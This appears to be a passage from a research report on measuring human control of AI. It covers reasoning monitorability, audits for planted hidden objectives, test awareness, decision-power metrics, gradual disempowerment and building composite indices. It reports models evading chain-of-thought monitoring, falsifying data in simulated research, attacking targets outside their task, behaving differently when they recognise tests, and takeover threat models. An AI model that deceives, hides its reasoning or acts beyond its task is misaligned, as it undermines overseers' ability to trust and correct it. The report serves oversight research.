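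OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Low scores are better, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text.

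The cause of the rise in controllability is uncertain. Controllability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and was associated with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly, and quite confident that Astra's new architecture didn't cause the rise. The architecture still alarmed several safety experts, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer read the reasoning at all.

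OpenAI still released Astra, and argued that the model respects security and safety limits more reliably than Sol. That argument relies on tests of behaviour, which are harder to check as the model's reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI says it will not accept this decline beyond some threshold without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. If OpenAI published a figure for that threshold, outsiders could check whether it keeps its promise.

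### What activations add

If models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will depend more on interpretability, the study of what a network's activations represent. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for translating such a vector into words.

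The lens measures how a small change in a vector at one layer would alter the final layer, where the model's next word is decided. For a layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector at that layer and h_final is the one at the end, for the current word or any later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts. This matters because a single prompt would mix what the model is generally ready to put into words with what that particular text makes it write. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for each word gives a short list of words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

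When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read faulty code or suspicious search results, the lens listed words for the problem before the model had mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens produced "reward" and "bias" in one that catered to biases in reward models, much like the model from the 2025 audit. It produced "secretly" and "trick" in the other, which tended to write malicious code.

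These words might be mere by-products of the model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the representations. When they suppressed all of them, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations that this training had added largely reversed the improvement. These results are good evidence that such representations affect what a model does.

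A list of words read from a model's internal states is still far from a reading of its goal. The word "reward" could appear because the model is seeking reward, is reading about rewards, or suspects that its instructions are a trap. The list also doesn't show what the model would give up to get the reward, or whether it pursues reward in every situation or only in this one. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and misses most of what the network represents. For both misbehaving models, the researchers already knew what the training was meant to produce.

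Other methods come closer to identifying a specific objective, at least when it is narrow. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives in each of two models: to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's ancient theory of how the planets move, and to slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god.

Some of the internal features the researchers extracted referred explicitly to the planted objective. Suppressing those features reduced the behaviour from 100% of cases to zero, while matched controls stayed at zero. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective can't choose such prompts as easily.

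*Diff Mining* examines how training changed the scores a model gives to possible next words. In the model with 52 false beliefs, the method found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that another of the beliefs was about. The colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text can determine which traces an auditor sees.

### Models that recognise tests

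A model's written reasoning and behaviour are less informative if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to think about the difference and act on it, and measures only the ability. Counting how often models mention a test gives a lower bound on how often they recognise one, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

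Activations can reveal some of this unspoken recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. At the best layer, it ranked a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the network contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

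Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better when they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that a model otherwise concealed. The effect probably differs between models and situations, which is a reason to measure it each time.

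Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that Astra was or wasn't aligned.

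OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 real tasks from its employees' work with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra mentioned a possible test more often than Sol (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%). However, it still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned one. This makes it less likely that Astra did better because it recognised the tests, although recognition it didn't mention could still have contributed.

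Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of real danger. But a model can misjudge whether a target is fake, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's security tests.

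### Candidate indicators

An organisation could publish three figures about its audits for hidden objectives.

*Discovery rate* is the share of planted objectives that auditors find. It should be reported with the training method, the tools, the number of attempts and the number of guesses allowed. An auditor who may name ten possible objectives will do better than an auditor who may name only one.

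*False-alarm rate* is the share of models without a planted objective in which auditors claim to find one. Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective is a poor way to keep this rate low. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that models without a planted objective may invent one when told in their instructions that they have one. Auditors should ask many times, because invented goals tend to be generic and vary between answers, whereas a model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same one repeatedly.

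*Agreement between methods* is how often separate methods reach the same verdict, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two methods each flag 10 of 100 models, and six of these are the same. The methods agree on 92 models, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. The corrected figure is (92 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is stronger evidence if one method uses the model's reasoning and the other its activations, since two monitors based on the same text can make the same mistake.

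The first two figures determine how much a clean audit is worth. If r is the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, d the discovery rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

r(1 − d) ÷ [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose r and f are both 10%. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 8.8% if the discovery rate d is 22%, to 6.7% if d is 42%, and to 0.6% if d is 95%. These figures assume that auditors find natural objectives as often as planted ones. If a model recognises the audit and behaves well for that reason, d may fall as low as f, in which case a clean audit leaves the probability at 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model that appeared to recognise the tests.

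## How decision power is divided between people and AI

A company can end up with very few people making its decisions even if none of its AI systems has a hidden objective. Audits of individual models can't detect this, because it depends on who takes part in each decision and whose agreement is enough to settle it. No widely accepted metrics exist for how concentrated decision power is, so Moon and Boudreaux propose ways to measure it. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

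### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. More exactly, a coalition is decisive for option x over option y if x always beats y when all its members prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

Suppose a hospital's five-member purchasing committee decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Four members who agree are also decisive, but their coalition isn't minimal because it could lose one member and still win.

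Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. The hospital committee has ten minimal coalitions, each with three human members. The committee can buy a scanner but can't change the nurses' pay, so a full description of the hospital would list the decisive coalitions for each kind of decision.

The model includes three routes by which AI can reduce people's power over collective decisions:

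- *Human disenfranchisement.* Fewer people take part. If two committee members leave because software now handles the routine purchases, three people remain, with three minimal coalitions of two. No AI has a vote, and each remaining person has more power than before.
- *AI enfranchisement.* AI systems become members of the group that decides.
- *AI agenda control.* AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

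### Two votes out of five

Suppose the hospital instead gives two of the five seats to copies of one model, which always vote together. This AI bloc needs only one person's support for a majority, and the three people can outvote it only if they all agree. There are four minimal coalitions, and only one consists entirely of people.

The Banzhaf index measures each voter's power in such a committee. It counts the cases in which a voter could alter the result by changing sides, then divides that number by the total for all voters. The three people can vote yes or no in eight combinations, and the AI bloc settles the result in the six where they disagree. Each person settles the result in only two cases, when the AI bloc is on one side and both other people are on the other. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so

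AI bloc's index = 6 ÷ 12 = 1/2

each person's index = 2 ÷ 12 = 1/6

The AI bloc therefore has two-fifths of the seats but half the voting power. The table shows how power changes as the hospital gives more seats to copies of the model.

| Seats held by AI copies | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people | AI's Banzhaf index | Each person's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1/5 |
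| 1 of 5 | 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds one AI seat, but the AI's power rises by 20, then 30, then 50 percentage points. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can help detect this kind of nonlinear change. In the last row, the hospital could truthfully report that people take part in every decision, even though the two people who still attend and vote can't affect any result.

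Two people who always voted together would have the same power as the two AI copies. AI members warrant closer monitoring because copies of one model are likely to agree more often than two employees with different training and experience. But the copies may disagree if they have different instructions or information. If they voted independently, their combined index would be only two-fifths. The hospital should use voting records to check how often the copies agree, and how often models from different companies do.

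The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. On that assumption, the three people disagree in 75% of votes, and the AI decides those. If they actually disagree in 20%, the AI decides only 20%. The index therefore measures how much power the rules give each voter, and voting records are needed to measure how often that power has affected the result.

### Choosing the shortlist

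An AI system that only selects the options people vote on has no vote itself, so its Banzhaf index is zero. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind of influence, called agenda control, is the most subtle of the three routes because people may never learn about the options an AI left out.

Suppose a five-member town council has to choose a use for an empty site and asks an AI to narrow forty proposals to two. The AI shortlists a car park and a warehouse, and the council votes 5–0 for the car park. The minutes record a unanimous human decision, but the AI had discarded a proposal for a clinic, which four of the five members would have preferred to the car park.

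Sometimes whoever writes the shortlist can choose the winner outright. Three voters might rank three options like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

If three people vote on pairs of options, it is possible that A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whoever picks the shortlist of two can then decide the result, even though the three people vote freely. A wins if the shortlist is A and B, B wins if it is B and C, and C wins if it is C and A.

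The AI can influence the council's decision without intending to manipulate it. It may have ranked the proposals by cost because nobody told it that the town lacked a clinic. Human clerks have always had some of this power, because a council can't debate forty proposals at length. The AI's shortlist should therefore be compared with the one a competent person would have made.

Vote counts don't provide the data for that comparison. The council would have to keep the full list of proposals and the AI's reason for each rejection. Chan and colleagues propose a survey of company decisions that asks whether AI generated the options, but its tick-boxes don't cover what the AI left out.

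Members could also write down their own ideas before they see the shortlist. Boudreaux does this before he consults a model, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If an AI both generates and screens the options, these notes may be the only evidence of what is missing from the shortlist.

A more rigorous test would give the full list to a separate panel for a random sample of decisions. Suppose the panel's choice differs from the council's in 40% of cases. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, so the council has a second panel choose from the same list, and the two panels differ in 25% of cases. The difference of 15 percentage points is a rough estimate of how often the shortlist changed the result, provided the panels resemble the council. The test would be affordable for planning applications but very expensive for a company's long-term strategy.

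Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task AI has authority over. A council that has two minutes for each shortlist, for example, is unlikely to ask about the other 38 proposals. He cares most about the trends in these measures, because each decision to delegate may be sensible, but thousands of them together can leave people deciding very little.

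### The end state

In the RAND model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The hospital committee with three AI copies has reached this state for purchasing but not for the hospital's other decisions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from this end state, which they treat as the point where the process becomes irreversible.

The number of minimal coalitions is a poor measure of this distance without information about their members. A dictatorship has one minimal coalition, which contains only the dictator. A committee of five people who must all agree also has one, but it contains all five people, so each of them has a veto and no AI has any power.

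Whether a group can leave the end state depends on who controls the group's rules. If the hospital's board can take back the AI seats, the committee's loss of power may last only until the next board meeting. Boudreaux is concerned that in the end state he describes, the AI systems themselves would have to decide to return power to people.

Some mathematical results suggest that groups with full control over their own rules can drift towards the end state even without AI. Suppose the five people on the original committee are each equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others. Each then gets the result they want about 69% of the time. Three of them, being a majority, can vote to exclude the other two. The three then get what they want 75% of the time, and the other two only 50%.

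Gafni (2025) studies voting rules that a group can use to replace the rule itself. He proves that if voters' preferences are independent and unbiased, and the rule may break ties in any way, only dictatorship is safe from being replaced. It survives because the dictator alone decides whether to stay in charge. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) models a group that repeatedly makes joint offers to an agent, such as a contractor, and can change its own procedures. In every equilibrium, the members eventually hand all authority to one member, voluntarily and permanently.

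Real committees seldom end this way, partly because laws and courts limit how a majority may change the rules, and partly because members care about fairness and their reputations. That is a reason to place the rules about AI members outside the control of any group in which AI can vote.

For high-stakes areas such as the military, democratic government and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering requiring a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition. If the hospital committee with two AI seats required a majority that included at least two people, the AI bloc could no longer pass a proposal with only one person's support, and its Banzhaf index would fall from one half to one quarter, the same as each person's. But any two people could then block a proposal, so the committee would approve fewer useful purchases as well as fewer bad ones. The rule also wouldn't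 ensure that the people had read the proposals they voted on.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence through "gradual disempowerment", without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an attempt by AI to seize power. Their argument concerns whole societies, which are much harder to describe as a set of coalitions than a committee is.

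One premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. The RAND model leaves out much of this dependence because it attributes people's power to their membership in decisive coalitions. A tax clerk may have no say in government policy, but a government that needs clerks can't mistreat them all. If AI does their work, the clerks lose their bargaining power even though every decisive coalition stays the same.

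*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people. In the economy, people would lose jobs and roles in decision-making. AI-generated content would transform culture and might manipulate people, and an AI-run bureaucracy would govern effectively but without democratic participation. The RAND model handles jobs with decision power and the bureaucracy fairly well, because a researcher can count the people and AI systems involved in each decision. It is less useful for culture, because social choice theory usually takes people's preferences as given. An AI could persuade all five members of a council to want the same thing without changing any coalition.

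One premise is that losses of human power in one area make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers might use its profits to lobby for laws that favour further automation. Researchers can apply the RAND metrics to the company and to the legislature, then check whether human power falls in both. Even if it does, they couldn't tell from the coalition counts whether one loss caused the other.

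One premise is that people will be unable to reverse the process. The RAND model defines a precise end state for this, but no society has a single committee that decides everything. Power could also remain divided among many competing AI systems. People might then have no influence even though the society had many minimal coalitions.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it down. People respond to what they think is happening. In a bank run, for example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People worried about AI could respond with strikes, protests and new laws that interrupt the growth of its power long before it was complete. Jedlička adds that some of the most serious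 disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. The premise about dependence matters because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that scenarios should include, and lock-in could make early losses permanent. Still, his point gives governments a reason to publish measurements of decision power early, while people can act on them.

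Other critics expect people to keep explicit control of nearly all AI-run organisations. AI advisers could warn people if a policy would eventually leave them powerless, and people could then use their votes, the courts or their rights as owners to change it. If the advisers are honest and the courts still work, this could prevent a decline that nobody wants. But it would help some people much more than others. A rich person's advisers could recommend strategies that need a lot of capital, while someone with no savings and no job might be unable to follow even excellent advice.

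Another criticism is that none of this is new, since wealth already buys influence and large companies sometimes ignore the law. Some supporters of the argument agree that AI continues an old trend, while others think the situation changes fundamentally once institutions no longer need people's work. The RAND metrics can't settle that dispute, but researchers could at least see whether an organisation's decision-making had changed if they measured coalitions before and after it adopted AI.

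### Which people hold the power

People can also lose power to other people who control AI systems. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that a dictator can be fully in command of an AI that identifies dissidents and censors speech. The dictatorship would get the highest possible score on an indicator that counted only the human share of decisions.

Rulers have long needed other people's cooperation, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator could do without it if AI that followed his commands performed the state's main functions. It adds that automated armies could make coups more likely, for example if insiders planted secret instructions in them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on an extreme case, in which a single person uses millions of superintelligent systems to seize power.

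The same thing could happen within a company. In an interview published by Qureshi, the speaker describes a company that lays off many employees and replaces them with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top.

When AI agents replace staff, a company or government loses people who could refuse an improper order. Suppose a minister orders 200 clerks to reject valid benefit claims, and each clerk has a 5% chance of refusing and alerting a court. If the clerks act independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99.99% (1 − 0.95^200). If AI agents do most of the work and only ten clerks remain, the chance falls to 40%. Clerks influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but an order that needs fewer people is generally easier to carry out. A list of decisive coalitions wouldn't show this change, because the minister has the formal power to decide in both cases.

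An indicator of decision power therefore needs at least two numbers. One is the share of power that people hold. The other is how widely they share it, which researchers can express as an effective number of people:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are each person's share of the total human power. Three people with equal power give an effective number of 3, and the number falls towards 1 as one person gains power at the others' expense. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

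The next table gives both numbers for committees with five votes, using the Banzhaf index. If an AI copy always votes as the chair instructs, its vote counts as the chair's.

| Members | Human share of power | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 100% | 5 |
| Four people, and one AI copy that obeys the chair | 100% | 3 |
| Three people, and two AI copies that form their own bloc | 50% | 3 |
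| Three people, and two AI copies that obey the chair | 100% | 1 |

The last two committees have the same number of people and AI copies. When the copies obey the chair, the human share of power is twice as high, but the chair controls three of the five votes, so the other two people have no power. A campaign to "put humans back in control" could move a committee from the third row to the fourth and report a large increase in human control.

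To calculate these figures, an analyst must find out whose instructions each AI member follows. The evidence includes who can change those instructions, who can read them, and whether the AI's votes change when a particular person's instructions do. The analyst should also record who supplies the model. If ten hospitals each give two committee seats to the same company's model, no single hospital's figures will show that one supplier may be able to influence all ten.

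A low effective number isn't always a sign of bad government. A surgeon may have to decide alone during an operation, and an elected minister may decide alone if courts can overturn the decision and voters can remove her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because one would also have to explain how the concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The figures should therefore come with a list of who can appeal against a decision, reverse it or dismiss the person who made it.

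Nguyen notes that measures to control AI can themselves concentrate power. Somebody has to hold the activity logs, the permission lists and the power to shut systems down. If one security chief controls all three, she may be able to stop a dangerous agent within seconds, but she could also watch her colleagues and shut down a rival's project. A company can reduce this risk by setting different rules for different actions. For example, it could let any one of five officers stop an agent but require three to agree before anyone restarts it or reads its logs.

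## How to build and validate an index of control

Human control takes several numbers to describe, two for decision power and at least one for each of the other parts. A board or regulator who receives a dozen figures will still want to know whether control has improved overall. One way to answer this is an index, or composite indicator, which combines several indicators into one number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre, describes ten steps for building one, from defining the subject to presenting the result. The OECD concedes that the work depends more on the builder's craft than on accepted scientific rules, so the builder has to justify each choice and test the result.

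### The subject and the unit

The builder starts by defining the construct, which is what the index should measure. Here the construct is human control, so the index excludes a system's capability and automation level, which affect how much control people need but are not forms of control. If an index counted high automation as low control, a company could raise its score by making engineers run routine tests by hand.

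*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) scores countries' AI policies. It reports each country's computing power, economy and workforce as context but gives no points for them. An index of control could likewise report capability and automation levels beside the score without including them in it.

An index of control can score a model, a deployment, a company or a whole society. Compliance with a shutdown request is a property of a model. Permissions and approvals belong to a deployment, meaning one model in one setting with particular people in charge. A company sets priorities, and a society has courts and voters who may or may not be able to overrule the company. The deployment is the natural unit for most of the indicators in this report, because the same model can be under good control in one setting and almost none in another. Averaging deployment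 scores into a company score can hide a serious problem. A company with 99 well-controlled deployments and one agent that can send customer data anywhere would still have an excellent average.

Prabhakar and colleagues also require evaluators, before scoring anything, to choose a cutoff date and list every document they will assess. Otherwise an evaluator could add a favourable document after seeing a weak result. A company could list its deployments in the same way, for example by including every deployment running on 1 March, even any it shut down in April.

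### Indicators and denominators

The next step is to choose at least one indicator for each part of control and state what it is a share of. One possible set is:

| Part of control | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Objectives that people proposed or substantially changed | All objectives adopted in the period |
| Permissions | Runs in which the agent stayed within its scope | Runs in which it could have left its scope |
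| Review | Planted faults that reviewers caught | All planted faults |
| Understanding | Pieces of work whose teams passed a comprehension audit | Pieces that auditors chose at random |
| Stopping | Drills that ended all activity within the time limit | All drills that the company began |
| The model's own aims | Planted objectives that auditors found | All planted objectives |
| Decision power | Decisions that people can settle without an AI's vote | All important decisions |

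A good indicator can mislead if its denominator is poorly chosen. Suppose a company begins 30 stop drills, calls off 10 when they start to go wrong, and succeeds in 18 of the other 20. It has passed 90% of the drills it completed but only 60% of those it began.

Indicators in different units need a common scale before anyone can combine them. One popular method gives the best performer in a group a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Suppose four companies take 2, 3, 4 and 60 minutes to stop their agents. The three fastest then score 1.00, 0.98 and 0.97, which makes them look nearly identical. If the slowest company leaves the group, the same three score 1.00, 0.50 and 0, although their times haven't changed. A fixed reference avoids this problem. For example, if an agent could do irreversible harm after ten minutes, a company's score can be the share of its drills that end within ten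 minutes, which doesn't depend on the other companies.

### Combining four scores

Suppose a company has divided its response to a runaway agent into four steps. Somebody has to notice the problem, alert a person with authority, get a decision from that person, and cut off the agent's access. The steps succeed in 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% of drills. Three common ways to combine the scores give very different results:

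mean = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.70

geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.52

minimum = 0.10

The minimum suits this company because the agent stops only if all four steps work. The response can't succeed more often than its weakest step, which works 10% of the time. If the steps fail independently of each other, the response succeeds in about 7% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A manager who saw only the mean of 0.70 would wrongly expect the agent to be stopped in most emergencies.

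The mean suits substitutes, where strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Suppose four review teams each check a quarter of an agent's changes. Three teams catch 90% of the faults in their share, and one catches 10%. If faults are spread evenly, the teams together catch 70%, which is the mean of their rates. But if all four teams checked every change and missed faults independently, they would together catch 99.91% of faults, far more than the mean. So the builder has to know how the parts work together before choosing a formula.

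A weak part lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean, but strong parts still partly compensate for it. The geometric mean might suit a combination of understanding and review, since reviewers who understand little of the work still catch some faults, though fewer than those who understand it. It drops to zero if any part scores zero, so it works badly with a scale that automatically gives the worst performer in the group a zero.

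A dashboard shows the separate scores side by side without a total. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to calculate one. Supporters say that a total summarises something real and attracts attention from the media and politicians. Opponents object mainly that the choice of weights is arbitrary. A total can also hide a low score. In the handbook's running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, Finland scores 74 out of 100 overall but only 19 for patents.

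For human control, a dashboard is usually better than a single number. Its readers mostly want to know which part to repair, and few people would accept that excellent record-keeping makes up for an agent nobody can stop. A dashboard also shows combinations of changes that a total can hide. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in AI's role in high-stakes decisions would be particularly worrying if defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time, yet a total might barely move if some other part improved that year. A single number is more useful for a narrow purpose, such as tracking one chain of safeguards in one deployment from month to month.

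### Weights, gaps and uncertainty

Anyone who does publish a weighted total has to choose the weights, and the OECD calls these value judgements whatever method produces them. Suppose a second company scores 0.7 on all four steps. With equal weights, both companies have a mean of 0.70. If the weak step has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, the first company's score is

0.9 − 0.8w

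It beats the second company if w is below 25% and loses if w is above 25%, even though the evidence about the companies is the same in both cases.

Giving every indicator the same weight is also a choice, and it can favor some parts of an index over others. If an index has six indicators of review and one of stopping, review counts six times as much as stopping. The builder can avoid this by weighting the parts first and then dividing each part's weight among its indicators. Two indicators that nearly always move together may also measure the same thing, which would then be counted twice, but a high correlation doesn't prove that they do. The OECD discusses an index of online business in which the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, and it is still debatable whether they measured one thing or two. Prabhakar and colleagues propose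 fixing the weights before scoring begins and requiring anyone who uses special weights to publish the result with equal weights as well.

Missing figures can distort a total even more than weights do. If the first company withheld its result for the weak step, its mean would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Prabhakar and colleagues mark an item "absent" when a proper search found nothing and "not scorable" when the evidence wasn't good enough to tell. They leave out items that are not scorable, publish the share of items they could score, and give no total if a whole category is missing.

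Leaving items out is fair only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to their value. People with high incomes, for example, are less likely to report their income, and the OECD notes that no statistical test can detect such a pattern. Companies may well be more willing to report good results than bad ones. A safer approach is to calculate the total twice, once with the missing score set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The first company's mean would then be between 0.68 and 0.93, which is too wide a range to present as a strong result.

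Small samples also add uncertainty. If the 10% success rate comes from one success in ten drills, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 40%. If the other three scores are treated as exact, the mean then ranges from 0.68 to 0.78 and the geometric mean from 0.34 to 0.74. The OECD recommends recalculating an index with different indicators, scales, weights and formulas, and publishing the range of results. If two companies swap ranks whenever the builder makes another reasonable choice, the index can't rank them.

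### Testing the index

A carefully built index can still fail to measure control. Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is named after, and five checks would help establish it.

*Agreement between raters.* Two people score the same cases separately, and the builder calculates their agreement before they discuss the results. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for scores on an ordered scale:

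weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two raters score how thoroughly people reviewed 100 code changes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores differ by one level on 18 changes and by two levels on 3. A common version of the kappa statistic squares these differences, so the observed disagreement is 18 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 30. If pairing their scores at random would produce a disagreement of 120, kappa is 1 − 30/120 = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters can then settle their differences, but the original scores should stay on record because they show which definitions were unclear. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet tested their own framework with several evaluators.

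To test whether the index is independent of capability, the builder compares it with capability scores across many deployments. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the index (0.9²), and the index adds little that a capability benchmark doesn't already provide. Some correlation is acceptable, because companies may put stricter safeguards on stronger models. A more direct check is to replace the model in one deployment with a stronger one and change nothing else. The scores for approval rules and access rights should stay the same.

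An index can also be tested by whether its scores predict later incidents. The builder records the scores in January and counts serious incidents from then until June, comparing incidents per agent run because raw counts can mislead. Suppose 20 high-scoring deployments have 3 incidents and 20 low-scoring ones have 9. If the low-scoring deployments also had three times as many agent runs, the incident rates are identical. Well-controlled deployments may also find more of their own incidents, so it is better to count only incidents that outsiders would have noticed. The most awkward problem is that people may act on the scores during the test. If managers see a low score in January and repair the fault in February, the predicted incidents never happen, and an accurate score looks wrong.

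The OECD suggests comparing an index with an outcome it should be related to, and it looks for explanations of the exceptions. Norway, for example, is much richer than one would expect from its technological achievement, because it has oil. Similarly, a deployment with a high control score and many incidents might have faced an unusual number of outside attacks.

One way to validate an index is to test how its score responds to a known change. In a safe copy of a company's systems, an experimenter removes an approval rule or halves the time for review, without telling the people who calculate the index. The score for that part of control should fall. The experimenter also rewords a policy without changing any permission, and the score should stay the same. An index based mainly on written policies could easily fail both tests.

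Exercises with planted faults can show whether teams with higher review scores catch more faults. Suppose the score is based on coverage and time spent, and one team scores 0.9 while another scores 0.6. If the first team catches 12 of 40 planted faults and the second catches 13 of the same 40, the score evidently measures something other than the ability to find faults. The test should include several kinds of work, because a team may be good at checking code and poor at checking data. It should also use faults that the index doesn't already include, because otherwise the score would be tested partly against its own inputs.

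### Anthropic's survey of its staff

A survey that Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report shows how several of these problems can occur together. Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. This question is about capability, but companies use the answers to decide how much control they need, and a survey about control could have the same faults.

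METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the employee survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The clearest problem is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result would not have shown whether staff considered the event nearly impossible or almost as likely as not.

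The result wasn't unanimous at first, as five of the 16 chose a higher answer. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share of all researchers with that view would have been between 14% and 56%. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave inconvenient answers can move the result in just one direction, and some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question.

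One of the five participants never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which counted the missing answer as a "no". METR pointed this out in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

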